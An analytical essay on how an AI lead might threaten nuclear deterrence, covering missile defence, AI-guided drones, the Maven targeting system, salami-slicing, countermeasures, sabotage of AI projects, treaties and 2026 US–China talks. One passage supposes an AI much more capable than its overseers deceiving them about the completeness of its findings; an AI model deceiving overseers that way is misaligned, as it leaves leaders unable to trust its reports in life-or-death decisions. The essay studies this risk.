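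The attacker could never test the combination properly. It could fire interceptors at its own missiles, but not at the rival's actual decoys just after a nuclear war had damaged the attacker's satellites and radars. Pimpale concedes that nobody could disguise a large interceptor constellation, so the rival would have years to respond, most simply by building more warheads.

### Delivery that avoids missile defence

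Some weapons can avoid part of a missile defence but not all of it. Putin has suggested that Russia's Sarmat missile can fly over the South Pole, away from most American ground-based interceptors. Hypersonic glide vehicles manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere, below the height at which midcourse interceptors work. Both attacks still begin with the launch of a large rocket, so a boost-phase defence could stop them. Glide vehicles are also heavy, and Pimpale notes that Sarmat can carry 16 ordinary warheads but only three of Russia's Avangard gliders.

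Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, would spend its flight inside the atmosphere, where orbital interceptors could not reach it. Russia said one flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours during a test in October 2025. Ordinary air defences can shoot down a missile that slow if they detect it in time, but they would have to cover every approach to the country.

Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo, is designed to cross an ocean and explode off a coastal city. Pimpale considers it the least credible threat. Nobody outside Russia has confirmed that it works, it can reach only coastal targets, and an attacker could sink most of the few submarines able to carry it. But he says Russia could leave Poseidons on the seabed, where the attacker would have to find each one. At 100 km an hour, a Poseidon would take two and a half days to travel 6,000 km, giving the attacker time to hunt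 for it. A torpedo moving that fast would also be noisy, but the threat of retaliation can deter an attack even if the retaliation would take days to arrive.

A state could also smuggle a nuclear weapon into a rival's territory before a war, in a shipping container or a private boat. Ukraine hid more than 100 drones in Russia for its attack on the bomber bases, and a small nuclear bomb takes up less room. Hiding a bomb is much riskier, though, because the state would have to trust a few agents with it for years, maintain it in secret and find a safe way to order its use. If the rival found it, it might treat the discovery as the start of an attack. The bomb also could not deter the rival unless the state announced it, which would start a search. But the rival could not count such weapons from space, and even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb already in a harbour.

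## Conventional superiority against a nuclear-armed opponent

A country that could not prevent nuclear retaliation might still use an AI lead to win conventional wars. Its forces might sink a rival's fleet, defend an ally or seize a disputed island, as long as the rival's leaders would rather accept the loss than use nuclear weapons.

### How AI could strengthen conventional forces

The cheapest improvement is to let a drone steer itself for the last part of its flight. The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches its video over a radio link, which jamming often breaks. With AI guidance, the pilot chooses a target and the software follows it even if the link fails. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites research by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which found that AI guidance raised hit rates in Ukraine from 10–20% to 70–80%. Breaking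 Defense (2025) gives a more cautious estimate of a three- or four-fold gain.

One guidance module costs $50 to $100. Suppose a $500 drone hits its target 15% of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. If adding a $100 module raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit costs $800.

AI can also speed up planning. The American military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Faster targeting lets an army hit vehicles and headquarters before they move.

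Third, AI could improve supply by predicting which units will run short of ammunition and planning deliveries, while automated factories replace losses. If two armies each lose 1,000 drones a day, and one country builds 3,000 a day while the other builds 1,000, the first country's stock will grow by 60,000 in a month while the second's stays the same.

### What armed forces had fielded by late 2026

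Ukraine has gone furthest with drones. President Zelensky said in July that it made 10 million a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko (2026), *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). AI guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range ones in 2026, Trench Art reports. People still make most of the important decisions. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration, though Zelensky has warned that AI could take the lead in battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis (2026), *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

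The best evidence that AI-guided drones can affect a whole campaign comes from attacks on Russian supply lines. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) describes drones that cost thousands of dollars, fly 30 to 200 km and find their targets despite jamming. In May 2026 analysts counted 130 strikes by such drones on supply vehicles, and Russia had its first monthly net loss of territory in years. The strikes averaged only about four a day along a very long front, so other causes probably contributed to the loss. But the analysts may have missed many strikes, and drivers who fear attack make fewer trips.

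Russia's newer drones also use AI to recognise targets, according to The Strategist. Ukraine shoots down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones, and Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on more of them and similar weapons in 2027 (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Only about 10% of Ukraine's strike drones get through Russian air defences and reach their targets, according to a British study cited in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. At that rate, the 300 long-range drones Ukraine makes each day would produce about 30 hits, and the 1,000 a day it plans to launch would produce about 100 (Militarnyi 2026, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*).

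The United States has far fewer drones. The deliveries in the first three rows below cost about $782 million and went to American forces in the Middle East, according to Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The figures for planned purchases come from Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026) and DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

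| American system | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drones | over 1,300 | delivered in 2026 |
| Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles | over 100 | delivered in 2026 |
| Counter-drone systems | over 24,000 | delivered in 2026 |
| Small drones from the latest Pentagon competition | about 60,000 | planned |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | 500 | planned by 2032 |

Ukraine makes 60,000 drones in just over two days. In September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants another $50 billion for autonomous systems (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). But China makes most of the world's small civilian drones, so an American lead in AI would not automatically give the United States more drones than China.

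The 2026 war with Iran tested AI-assisted targeting on a large scale. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with help from the Maven Smart System, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The number of people using Maven doubled to over 100,000 during the year. Pentagon officials admit they are short of secure computing power and have not yet connected their supply data well enough to prepare for a long war.

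By July, the American commander in the Iran war reportedly said the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why the bombing did not force it to give in. But the United States did not try to conquer Iran, and Maven, the AI system it used for targeting, is far from superhuman. Better AI might also have helped planners see which targets mattered.

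### Limits on victory and opportunities to fight

Nuclear weapons limit what a stronger army can safely win, because leaders facing conquest or collapse may use them. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use against a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that even North Korea can resist pressure on matters it cares about, although the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic strength.

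Nuclear weapons may also make smaller wars more likely. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight below that level. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in detail in 1961.

*Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) compares two explanations of the paradox. In the red-line model, mutual fear of nuclear war keeps small conflicts small, so a country with better conventional forces can use them fairly safely. In the brinkmanship model, any fighting might get out of control, and states deliberately run that risk to win concessions. An AI-equipped army would be less useful in that model, because a weaker opponent could raise the risk of nuclear war instead of trying to win the battle.

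Johnson favours the brinkmanship model and thinks AI would make brinkmanship more dangerous by speeding up war and reducing human control. He borrows a comparison from Jervis, who wrote that better brakes would not make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster to seem equally frightening. Johnson illustrates his argument mainly with two fictional wars over Taiwan, which show how escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

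### Three attacks on nuclear-armed states

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces on land that Israel had occupied since 1967, even though Israel almost certainly had a few nuclear weapons. Egypt planned to hold only a strip beside the Suez Canal. In the first days Syrian tanks nearly broke through the Golan Heights towards northern Israel. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan reportedly proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Within three weeks Israeli troops had crossed the canal and were about 100 km from Cairo.

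India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following year, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir. India lost more than 500 soldiers driving them out. The Indian government ordered its forces not to cross the line, even though this meant attacking uphill against prepared positions. Pakistan withdrew its remaining troops in July under American pressure.

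Ukraine's invasion of the Kursk region in August 2024 was the first foreign occupation of Russian territory since the Second World War. Ukraine claimed to have taken about 1,300 square km, or roughly 0.008% of Russia. Russian forces, helped by North Korean troops, recovered nearly all of it by the following spring.

These wars show that nuclear weapons do not reliably deter a limited attack. They are weaker evidence for the paradox, because Kargil was the only one in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Pakistan's generals apparently expected India's fear of nuclear war to limit its response, as the paradox predicts. But India and Pakistan had already fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before either had nuclear weapons. Johnson also cites Francesco Bailo and Benjamin Goldsmith's warning that research on the paradox relies too heavily on the India–Pakistan and American–Soviet rivalries.

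The wars are consistent with a limit on what attackers can win, but they don't show where that limit is. None of the attackers came close to overthrowing a nuclear-armed government, and Egypt never intended to. The defenders also had a good alternative to nuclear weapons, because they could recover the lost ground with conventional forces. A country facing a far superior AI-equipped army might not have that alternative, so its leaders might use nuclear weapons in response to a loss that Israel, India or Russia could tolerate for a few months.

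### Dominance by small steps

A country with an AI lead could avoid a decisive battle and make many small gains, each too small for its opponent to start a nuclear war over. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls this salami-slicing. In its example, the United States gradually builds overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan while AI-generated propaganda persuades influential people in China that a war would end in an embarrassing defeat. Deniable automated attacks could meanwhile hold back China's industry and military research.

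Small effects of this kind would accumulate. If sabotage cut a rival's economic growth from 5% a year to 3%, its economy would be about a third smaller after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. But sabotage on that scale would be hard to deny for 20 years, especially if only one country benefited from it.

Gradual gains against a nuclear-armed state have worked before. Between 2013 and 2016, China built artificial islands with airfields and harbours on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. The United States objected but did not consider any single reef worth a war. But the islands mattered far less to the United States than Taiwan does to China. Winter-Levy describes the record of using sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed", and says even that is generous.

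The main objection, which the essay raises, is that nobody knows in advance which demand will be too much. A leader may accept a serious loss or react violently to a minor insult, depending on domestic politics, personal honour and fear of losing power. Even small risks at each step add up, as this table shows for independent risks.

| Chance that each step leads to nuclear use | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
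|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The risk may also grow with each step, because the rival has less left to lose, though it might fall if leaders get used to giving way.

Supporters of the gradual route could reply that better prediction would reveal the threshold for nuclear use. An AI that had studied decades of a leader's decisions, and perhaps read stolen messages between advisers, might predict which demands were safe. If it reduced the risk of disaster per step from 5% to 0.1%, the total risk over fifty steps would fall from about 92% to about 5%, which a ruthless government might accept.

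But it would be very hard to check that the risk was so low. Even if 50 similar confrontations had passed without nuclear use, the true risk could still be as high as about 6% each time. The opponent's leaders may not know their own threshold for nuclear use until they reach it. In autumn 2022 American officials reportedly put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon as high as 50% if its army faced collapse around Kherson, in southern Ukraine. Russia withdrew from the city in November without using one, although it had declared the region part of Russia weeks earlier. The estimate may still have been reasonable, since the army escaped intact and a single outcome cannot show whether such an estimate was right.

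An attacker might try to change the threshold through persuasion instead of predicting it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that superhuman persuasion would work well on people without AI help, but that leaders' own AI advisers would protect them, partly because the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. That protection would be weaker if the attacker's AI were years ahead of theirs. Even then, leaders could refuse to reconsider a few fixed commitments, however good the arguments sounded.

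### How conventional fighting could threaten nuclear forces by accident

An army can damage a rival's nuclear forces while trying only to win a conventional war, because many states use the same bases, sensors and communications for conventional and nuclear operations. The political scientist Barry Posen examined this danger in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*.

China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American forces defending ships near Taiwan would want to destroy DF-26 launchers, but they might not know which ones had nuclear warheads. Russia's bombers also have both roles, so Ukraine's drone attack on their bases weakened Russia's nuclear force too. A radar that guides air defences may also warn of nuclear attack. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes a similar danger in space, where anti-satellite weapons threaten satellites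 that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

Submarines are especially hard to tell apart. If a rival has 20 submarines at sea, including two missile submarines, and the attacker sinks five at random, the chance of sinking at least one missile submarine is about 45%. Attacking the naval base or the transmitter that serves the whole fleet could also cut off the missile submarines.

Faster targeting makes such mistakes more likely, because officers have less time to check each target. If one target in 1,000 had a nuclear role that planners had missed, a campaign against 13,000 targets would hit about 13 such targets. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians. O'Connor cites reports that blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

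AI could also prevent some of these accidents by comparing every target with a list of suspected nuclear sites and warning planners before a strike. The armed forces would have to ask for that feature and keep the list current. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government, told O'Connor that the armed forces rarely request tools for preventing civilian harm. The list would miss any nuclear site that the rival had successfully hidden.

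The rival's leaders would have to decide whether the damage was accidental or the start of a disarming strike, perhaps with some of their radars and communications already destroyed. The further ahead they believed the attacker's AI to be, the less likely they would be to think the damage was accidental.

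## How a lagging power can protect its deterrent

A country that thought a rival's AI lead was endangering its nuclear forces would respond while the rival was still building its satellites, drones and interceptors. The outcome would depend on whether the rival deployed them before the lagging country could adapt. Pimpale estimates that deployment would take two to five years once the AI lead was large enough, and thinks the lagging country should act early because its options become harsher and riskier as the gap grows.

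### Responses and their price

The costs and times in this table are rough, and assume a country that already has nuclear missiles on land and at sea.

| Response | Cost | Delay | Needs advanced AI? | Added risk of accidental war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads, silos and mobile launchers | high | several years | no | low |
| More of the existing submarines at sea | moderate | weeks to months | no | low |
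| New submarines | about $10 billion each at American prices | about ten years | no, though it could help make them quieter | low |
| Warheads fitted and launchers dispersed | low | days to weeks | no | moderate |
| Launch on warning | moderate | years, if the country lacks the sensors | no | high |
| Weapons of last resort | low | months to years | no | moderate to high |

None of these responses needs advanced AI, and neither do simple decoys or faster-burning missiles. But a country with poor AI would have more trouble protecting its command networks from hackers with much better AI.

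Building more launchers makes the attacker's task harder, but the attacker can catch up. Suppose again that a country has 300 launchers and the attacker destroys each with a probability of 0.99. Doubling the force to 600 cuts the attacker's chance of destroying them all from about 5% to 0.2%. The attacker can restore the 5% by halving its failure rate from one launcher in 100 to one in 200. Pimpale expects a build-up to work in the short term. The Soviet Union built a huge stockpile of warheads partly in response to American missile defence plans. Earlier arms races ended when both sides found them too expensive, but if AI keeps cutting the leader's costs, only the lagging country will have that reason to stop.

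Sending more submarines to sea is quicker. If the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance that at least one survives rises from 5% with one at sea to 14% with three. This would help China less than it would help most countries. Kristensen and colleagues report that China's submarines are noisy and that even the newest missiles they carry cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. Chinese leaders have also been reluctant to let the armed forces hold nuclear warheads in peacetime, and recent corruption purges have probably made them more reluctant.

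Fitting warheads to missiles and dispersing the launchers would remove the attacker's best opportunity, a surprise strike on forces in garrison. But more weapons would be on the move and more people would handle them, which raises the risk of accidents. During the Cold War, the United States kept armed nuclear bombers in the air until crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. A sudden dispersal could also look like preparation for an attack.

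Of the ways to protect missiles in silos, launch on warning carries the greatest risk of starting a war by mistake. If the chance of a mistaken launch were one in 1,000 each year, the chance over 20 years would be about 2%. That risk would be worth taking only for a country that would otherwise face a larger risk of nuclear attack. Leaders may misjudge which risk is larger because they can imagine a disarming strike more easily than a computer fault.

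Sending existing submarines to sea is the only quick response that is also relatively safe. Other safer responses, such as building more launchers, take time, so a country can use them only if it learns early that its forces are becoming vulnerable. If it learns late, it may have little choice but to put its missiles on a hair trigger. Pimpale warns in his shorter article that governments may shorten their decision times as soon as they believe AI threatens their deterrent, even if it doesn't yet.

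Weapons of last resort would cause damage without getting past the leader's missile defences. Pimpale considers salted bombs, nuclear weapons designed to produce as much lasting fallout as possible, which the lagging power would explode on its own territory so that the wind carried the fallout abroad. Most of it would land nearby, so the lagging power would suffer far more than its enemy. Pimpale estimates that deaths in the leading country could range from tens of thousands to millions, depending on the number of bombs and how well people sheltered. The bombs could deter only if the lagging power announced them, which would give the leader time to prepare and to target them. They would also threaten neighbouring countries, which might respond with sanctions. Biological weapons would be even harder to control, and a laboratory accident could kill the lagging power's own people.

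### China's build-up since 2020

China began expanding its nuclear arsenal before anyone had an AI lead large enough to threaten its forces. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and in the low 600s by 2024, an increase of about 100 a year, though growth has since slowed. China began work on the first of its three new silo fields in March 2020. Including new silos for its older DF-5 missile, it is building about 350 silos, more than Russia has and about three-quarters as many as the United States has. CNN found that sites connected with China's missile production and missile forces had grown by 21 million square feet (about 2 square km) since early 2020.

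The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has about 620 now, so it would need to add roughly 95 a year. An earlier Pentagon projection of 1,500 by 2035 no longer appears in its reports, but Kristensen and colleagues consider it feasible. American forecasts have been both too low and too high. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the former head of US Strategic Command as saying that China had outpaced every previous estimate. But in 1984 American intelligence projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, a number China still hasn't reached.

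Nuclear material may limit how fast China can add warheads after 2030. Its existing stocks are enough for about 1,000 warheads, and building many more would require new production. By some estimates, two new reactors could supply over 330 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at 4 kg each. China says the reactors are for civilian use.

The Chinese government says it keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires and is not in an arms race. It has barely acknowledged the silo fields. Chinese strategists have written more openly. A 2023 article by Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan examined Chinese-language writings and found that many of the writers feared American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, which together might leave China unable to retaliate. Tong Zhao, a Chinese scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2024 that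 politics mattered more, because China's leaders believed a larger arsenal would make the United States treat their country with more respect.

Kristensen and colleagues think several motives contributed to the expansion, including survival, missile defence and prestige. If fear for the arsenal's survival is the main cause, American progress in AI should speed up the expansion, and credible limits on American weapons might slow it. If the main cause is prestige, such limits would have less effect.

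### Comparing the clocks

| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| Leader's whole system for a disarming strike | 2 to 5 years, by Pimpale's estimate |
| Leader's missile defence | 3 to 5 years, by Pimpale's estimate |
| Starlink, for comparison | about 10,500 satellites in seven years |
| China's 320 new desert silos | more than 100 loaded in under six years, according to the Pentagon, and work continues |
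| First Columbia-class submarine | 11 years, from 2020 to 2031 |
| Dispersing existing launchers | days to weeks |

If the leader took only two years, a country that started building silos or submarines at the same time would finish too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly warns, based on the Columbia-class schedule, that it may be impossible to stay ahead of an adversary whose science is moving much faster. If the leader took five years, a rival could complete many silos in time, provided it noticed the threat quickly. Outside researchers found China's silo fields more than a year after work began, although American intelligence may have known earlier.

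But Pimpale's estimate is a forecast, while China's times come from actual projects and include their delays. Some of the silos apparently had faulty lids that China had to repair. The leader's projects would have faults too. Starlink has grown by an average of about 1,500 satellites a year. To put 100,000 interceptors into orbit in five years, the leader would have to launch 20,000 a year, about 13 times Starlink's average growth. A few hundred radar satellites for finding launchers could be ready much sooner, but finding launchers is only part of a disarming strike.

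The lagging country also has a head start. China has already built most of the silos it would need in such a race, and Russia has had a large force for decades. The leader must complete several systems and make them work together, while the rival may keep its deterrent if only one kind of force survives. However, Pimpale argues that better AI would let the leader answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise the next. That is plausible for software but less so for anything the leader has to manufacture and launch again.

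### When the leader would win

A leading power would have the best chance if it could hide its preparations. Pimpale suggests that it might disguise weapons in orbit as data centres, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Radar satellites and underwater drones might also avoid suspicion because they have peaceful uses. But the leading power could not hide a large constellation of interceptors, so a secret plan would have to do without most of its missile defence. Building the defence openly would give the rival years to respond. The leading power could say the interceptors were meant to stop small attacks, as the United States says of Golden Dome, but the rival might not believe it.

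One advantage for the leader of building openly is that the rival might give in without a war. A secret capability can't intimidate anyone until the leader reveals it.

A sudden jump in AI could also leave the rival too little time to respond, especially if the leader could exploit it with equipment already in place, such as by turning communications satellites into radars. Jumps in cyberattack capability are the most likely to arrive this quickly. If a jump only produced better designs, the leader would still have to build factories, and the rival could see them being built.

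The leader would also do better against a country with little AI of its own. China is only months behind the United States in AI, has enormous factories and can afford to keep expanding, but it keeps nearly all its warheads in storage. Russia has many more warheads ready to launch, but it has little AI of its own, a much smaller economy and trouble replacing old equipment. Its new Sarmat missile apparently exploded in its silo during a test in 2024.

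In a race lasting two or three years, Russia would probably be harder to disarm, because it starts with more weapons on higher alert. Over ten years or more, China should be better placed to respond. Russia could quickly put reserve warheads on missiles that now carry fewer than their maximum, and no treaty has prevented this since New START expired. Each surviving missile would then be more dangerous, but the attacker would have no more missiles to find. Russia and China could also help each other. In 2024 the Financial Times cited US naval researchers who said Russia was already helping China make quieter submarines.

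### Sabotaging the leader's AI

A lagging country might instead try to stop the lead from growing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each country would refrain from seeking dominance because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt.

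A lagging power could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks to bombing, and want governments to agree on what each step means to reduce the risk of misunderstanding.

Secret interference can work because engineers find it hard to tell why a large training run has failed. In 2024 an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance apparently disrupted colleagues' training runs for months. A government's spies could presumably do more, although a project that expected them would be better guarded. Pimpale thinks that combining several kinds of cyberattack might delay a leader by several months. A five-month delay would cut a seven-month lead to two months, but would hardly matter if the leader were three years ahead. The leader could sabotage its rival in return.

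Stealing AI secrets may help a lagging power more than sabotage, since theft speeds up its own progress instead of only slowing the leader's. The lagging power might have to choose between the two, because its spies may lose their access if the leader discovers the sabotage.

Critics of MAIM doubt that countries would know when to act. *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that deterrence needs a clear line that both sides can recognise in time. AI often improves gradually, and the most worrying progress may happen inside a company's computers. MAIM threatens a response to research, which is harder to detect than the attack that would trigger nuclear retaliation. Defenders of MAIM can reply that Cold War deterrence also depended on vague threats, and that large data centres are easy to see even if their work is not.

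An attack on the leader's data centres is also hard to time. Destroying them slows the training of new models, but running existing models takes much less computing power. By the time a government is frightened enough to attack, the leader may already have the AI it needs to design its weapons. Attacking earlier would mean risking war over a threat that might never appear.

A missile attack on data centres could look like the start of a nuclear war. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres in remote places, as governments did with missile silos. An attack would then be less likely to kill civilians or to look like an attempt to kill the country's leaders, but it might also be more tempting.

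The three who proposed MAIM have been accused of advocating attacks. They reply that it describes how the leading AI powers already treat each other. That seems right about spying and perhaps about minor sabotage, but no government has yet shown that it would risk war to stop another country's AI project. The threat to bomb data centres also depends on nuclear deterrence, because a country that could not retaliate would have little to stop the leader from responding with overwhelming force. MAIM might therefore protect a nuclear deterrent that still works, but it could not replace one that had failed.

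### What a treaty could limit

In his shorter article, Pimpale says that a leader has no incentive to join a treaty that would benefit only the lagging country. He is more hopeful in his longer study, which draws on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 argument that because war is costly, there should usually be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. A leader might also want a deal if it is unsure how large its lead is, or fears that its rival will adopt launch on warning and start a war by mistake. If both countries were sabotaging each other's AI projects, the leader might agree to slow down in return for an end to the sabotage.

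The terms of a deal would probably be harsh for the lagging country. A leader that expects to be much stronger in five years will bargain on that expectation, even if the gap looks small today. Pimpale thinks the leader might demand access to minerals and markets, or most of the future wealth from space. He still thinks the lagging country should usually accept, because later offers would be worse. His argument depends on the lagging country being sure that the gap will keep growing, which the evidence on AI progress does not yet establish.

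| What a treaty could limit | How the other side could check | What might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors and radar satellites | tracking in orbit and inspection before launch | a satellite's second purpose |
| Silos, launchers and submarines | satellite images and inspections, as under New START | missiles and warheads in storage |
| Computing power | electricity use, cooling equipment and visits to data centres | smaller or disguised sites |
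| What the AI can do | tests by inspectors | abilities that the tests miss |

Interceptors in orbit may be the best subject for a treaty, because they are easy to count and a disarming strike probably depends on them. Limiting AI is harder, since the same system can design both medicines and missiles. Both Pimpale and Hendrycks et al. suggest using AI as an inspector. It could examine secret designs, report only whether they broke the rules, and then have its memory erased. Each side would first have to confirm that the other had not tampered with the inspector, which would be difficult for the country with the weaker AI.

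A leader would also have to convince its rival that it would keep an agreement once it was stronger. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972, but the United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. Pimpale suggests that the leader could deposit valuable military designs or AI models, which the rival would receive if the leader broke the agreement. The designs or models would have to be good enough to restore the rival's deterrent years later, and somebody would have to protect them from the leader's hackers.

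### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not limited any of the systems a disarming strike would need. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, both governments said they wanted a relationship of "strategic stability". In arms control that phrase usually means neither side could gain by striking first, but Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that China was referring to politics and economics as much as to arms control.

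In September, American and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. They warned that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to nearly identical official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. These channels could make accidental war less likely if officials answer them in a crisis and believe what they hear.

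Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions only Xi's call to keep AI under human control and a plan to draw up further steps towards strategic stability. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

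Even a firm rule like this would not protect a nuclear deterrent. An attacker could use AI to find every submarine, plan the strike and guide the missiles, and still follow the rule as long as a person gave the order. The other side also could not easily check that a person had made the decision. In the same week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

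## Whether leaders would trust and use a disarming capability

A government might build everything it needs for a disarming strike and never launch one. Its leaders would have to believe the strike would work and expect to gain more from launching or threatening it than they risked losing.

Leaders can easily misjudge whether a disarming capability exists. Press (2023) writes in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that at times in the Cold War the United States was trailing every Soviet submarine, and that the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed it was. The opposite mistake, believing in a capability that doesn't work, would be far worse for the attacker.

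### Why nobody could rehearse the strike

An attacker can test many of the parts of a disarming strike. It can even practise tracking the rival's own forces, as Press thinks the United States is probably doing today. But it cannot test whether all the parts would work together at the same time against crews who have just realised they are under attack. A realistic rehearsal would also look like the start of a war to the rival.

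Even if a government could rehearse a disarming strike in full, it would need 59 complete successes in a row to be 95% sure that the strike fails less than one time in 20. To be equally sure that it fails less than one time in 100, it would need 299. In reality, planners would have to use a model to combine the results of tests on the strike's parts, and nobody could test the model's assumptions about how those parts interact.

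### An AI that says it has found everything

Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. She doubts he would simply believe it. That certainty would require the system to detect every decoy and disguise. She cites Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, who argues that AI could improve military deception as well as detection.

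Officers could check whether the launchers on the AI's list were really there, but checking that none was missing would be much harder. Suppose spies working separately from the AI find 20 of China's 132 mobile launchers, and all 20 are on the list. If the list were missing one launcher, there would still be about an 85% chance of this result. Even if it were missing 16, the chance would be about 6%. The calculation assumes that spies are as likely to find a well-hidden launcher as any other, which they probably aren't.

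A second AI could check the first one's work, but the two might make the same mistakes if they had learned from the same satellite images. The people overseeing the AI might also be unable to tell an honest error from deliberate deception if it were much more capable than they were.

A president might still reasonably trust an AI that had correctly predicted thousands of submarine and launcher movements over several years. But that record would come from peacetime, when crews may not use their best hiding places.

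Leaders do act on intelligence they cannot confirm, as two American decisions show, though neither put American cities at risk. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, American analysts' estimates of the chance that he was in the house ranged from 40% to 95%, and President Obama went ahead. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of confident reports about weapons that did not exist.

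There is little direct evidence about how leaders would treat AI advice in a nuclear crisis. In an experiment Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, about 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from AI or from a person. Participants who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, and those who knew more were less prone to this. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result suggests only that a leader with a shallow understanding of AI might be easier to convince than one who knew nothing about it.

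### A 5% chance of losing several cities

Suppose a government is 95% confident that no weapon would get through. If failure would destroy several of its cities and kill 10 million of its people, the expected toll is 500,000 deaths, not counting anyone in the rival country. That is more than the roughly 400,000 American military deaths in the Second World War.

Few leaders would risk retaliation to win an ordinary dispute, but they would have more reason to strike if they expected the rival to attack. Suppose a full-scale attack would kill 100 million of their people, while retaliation after a disarming strike would kill an expected 500,000. The strike would then lower their country's expected deaths whenever the chance of that attack is above 0.5%.

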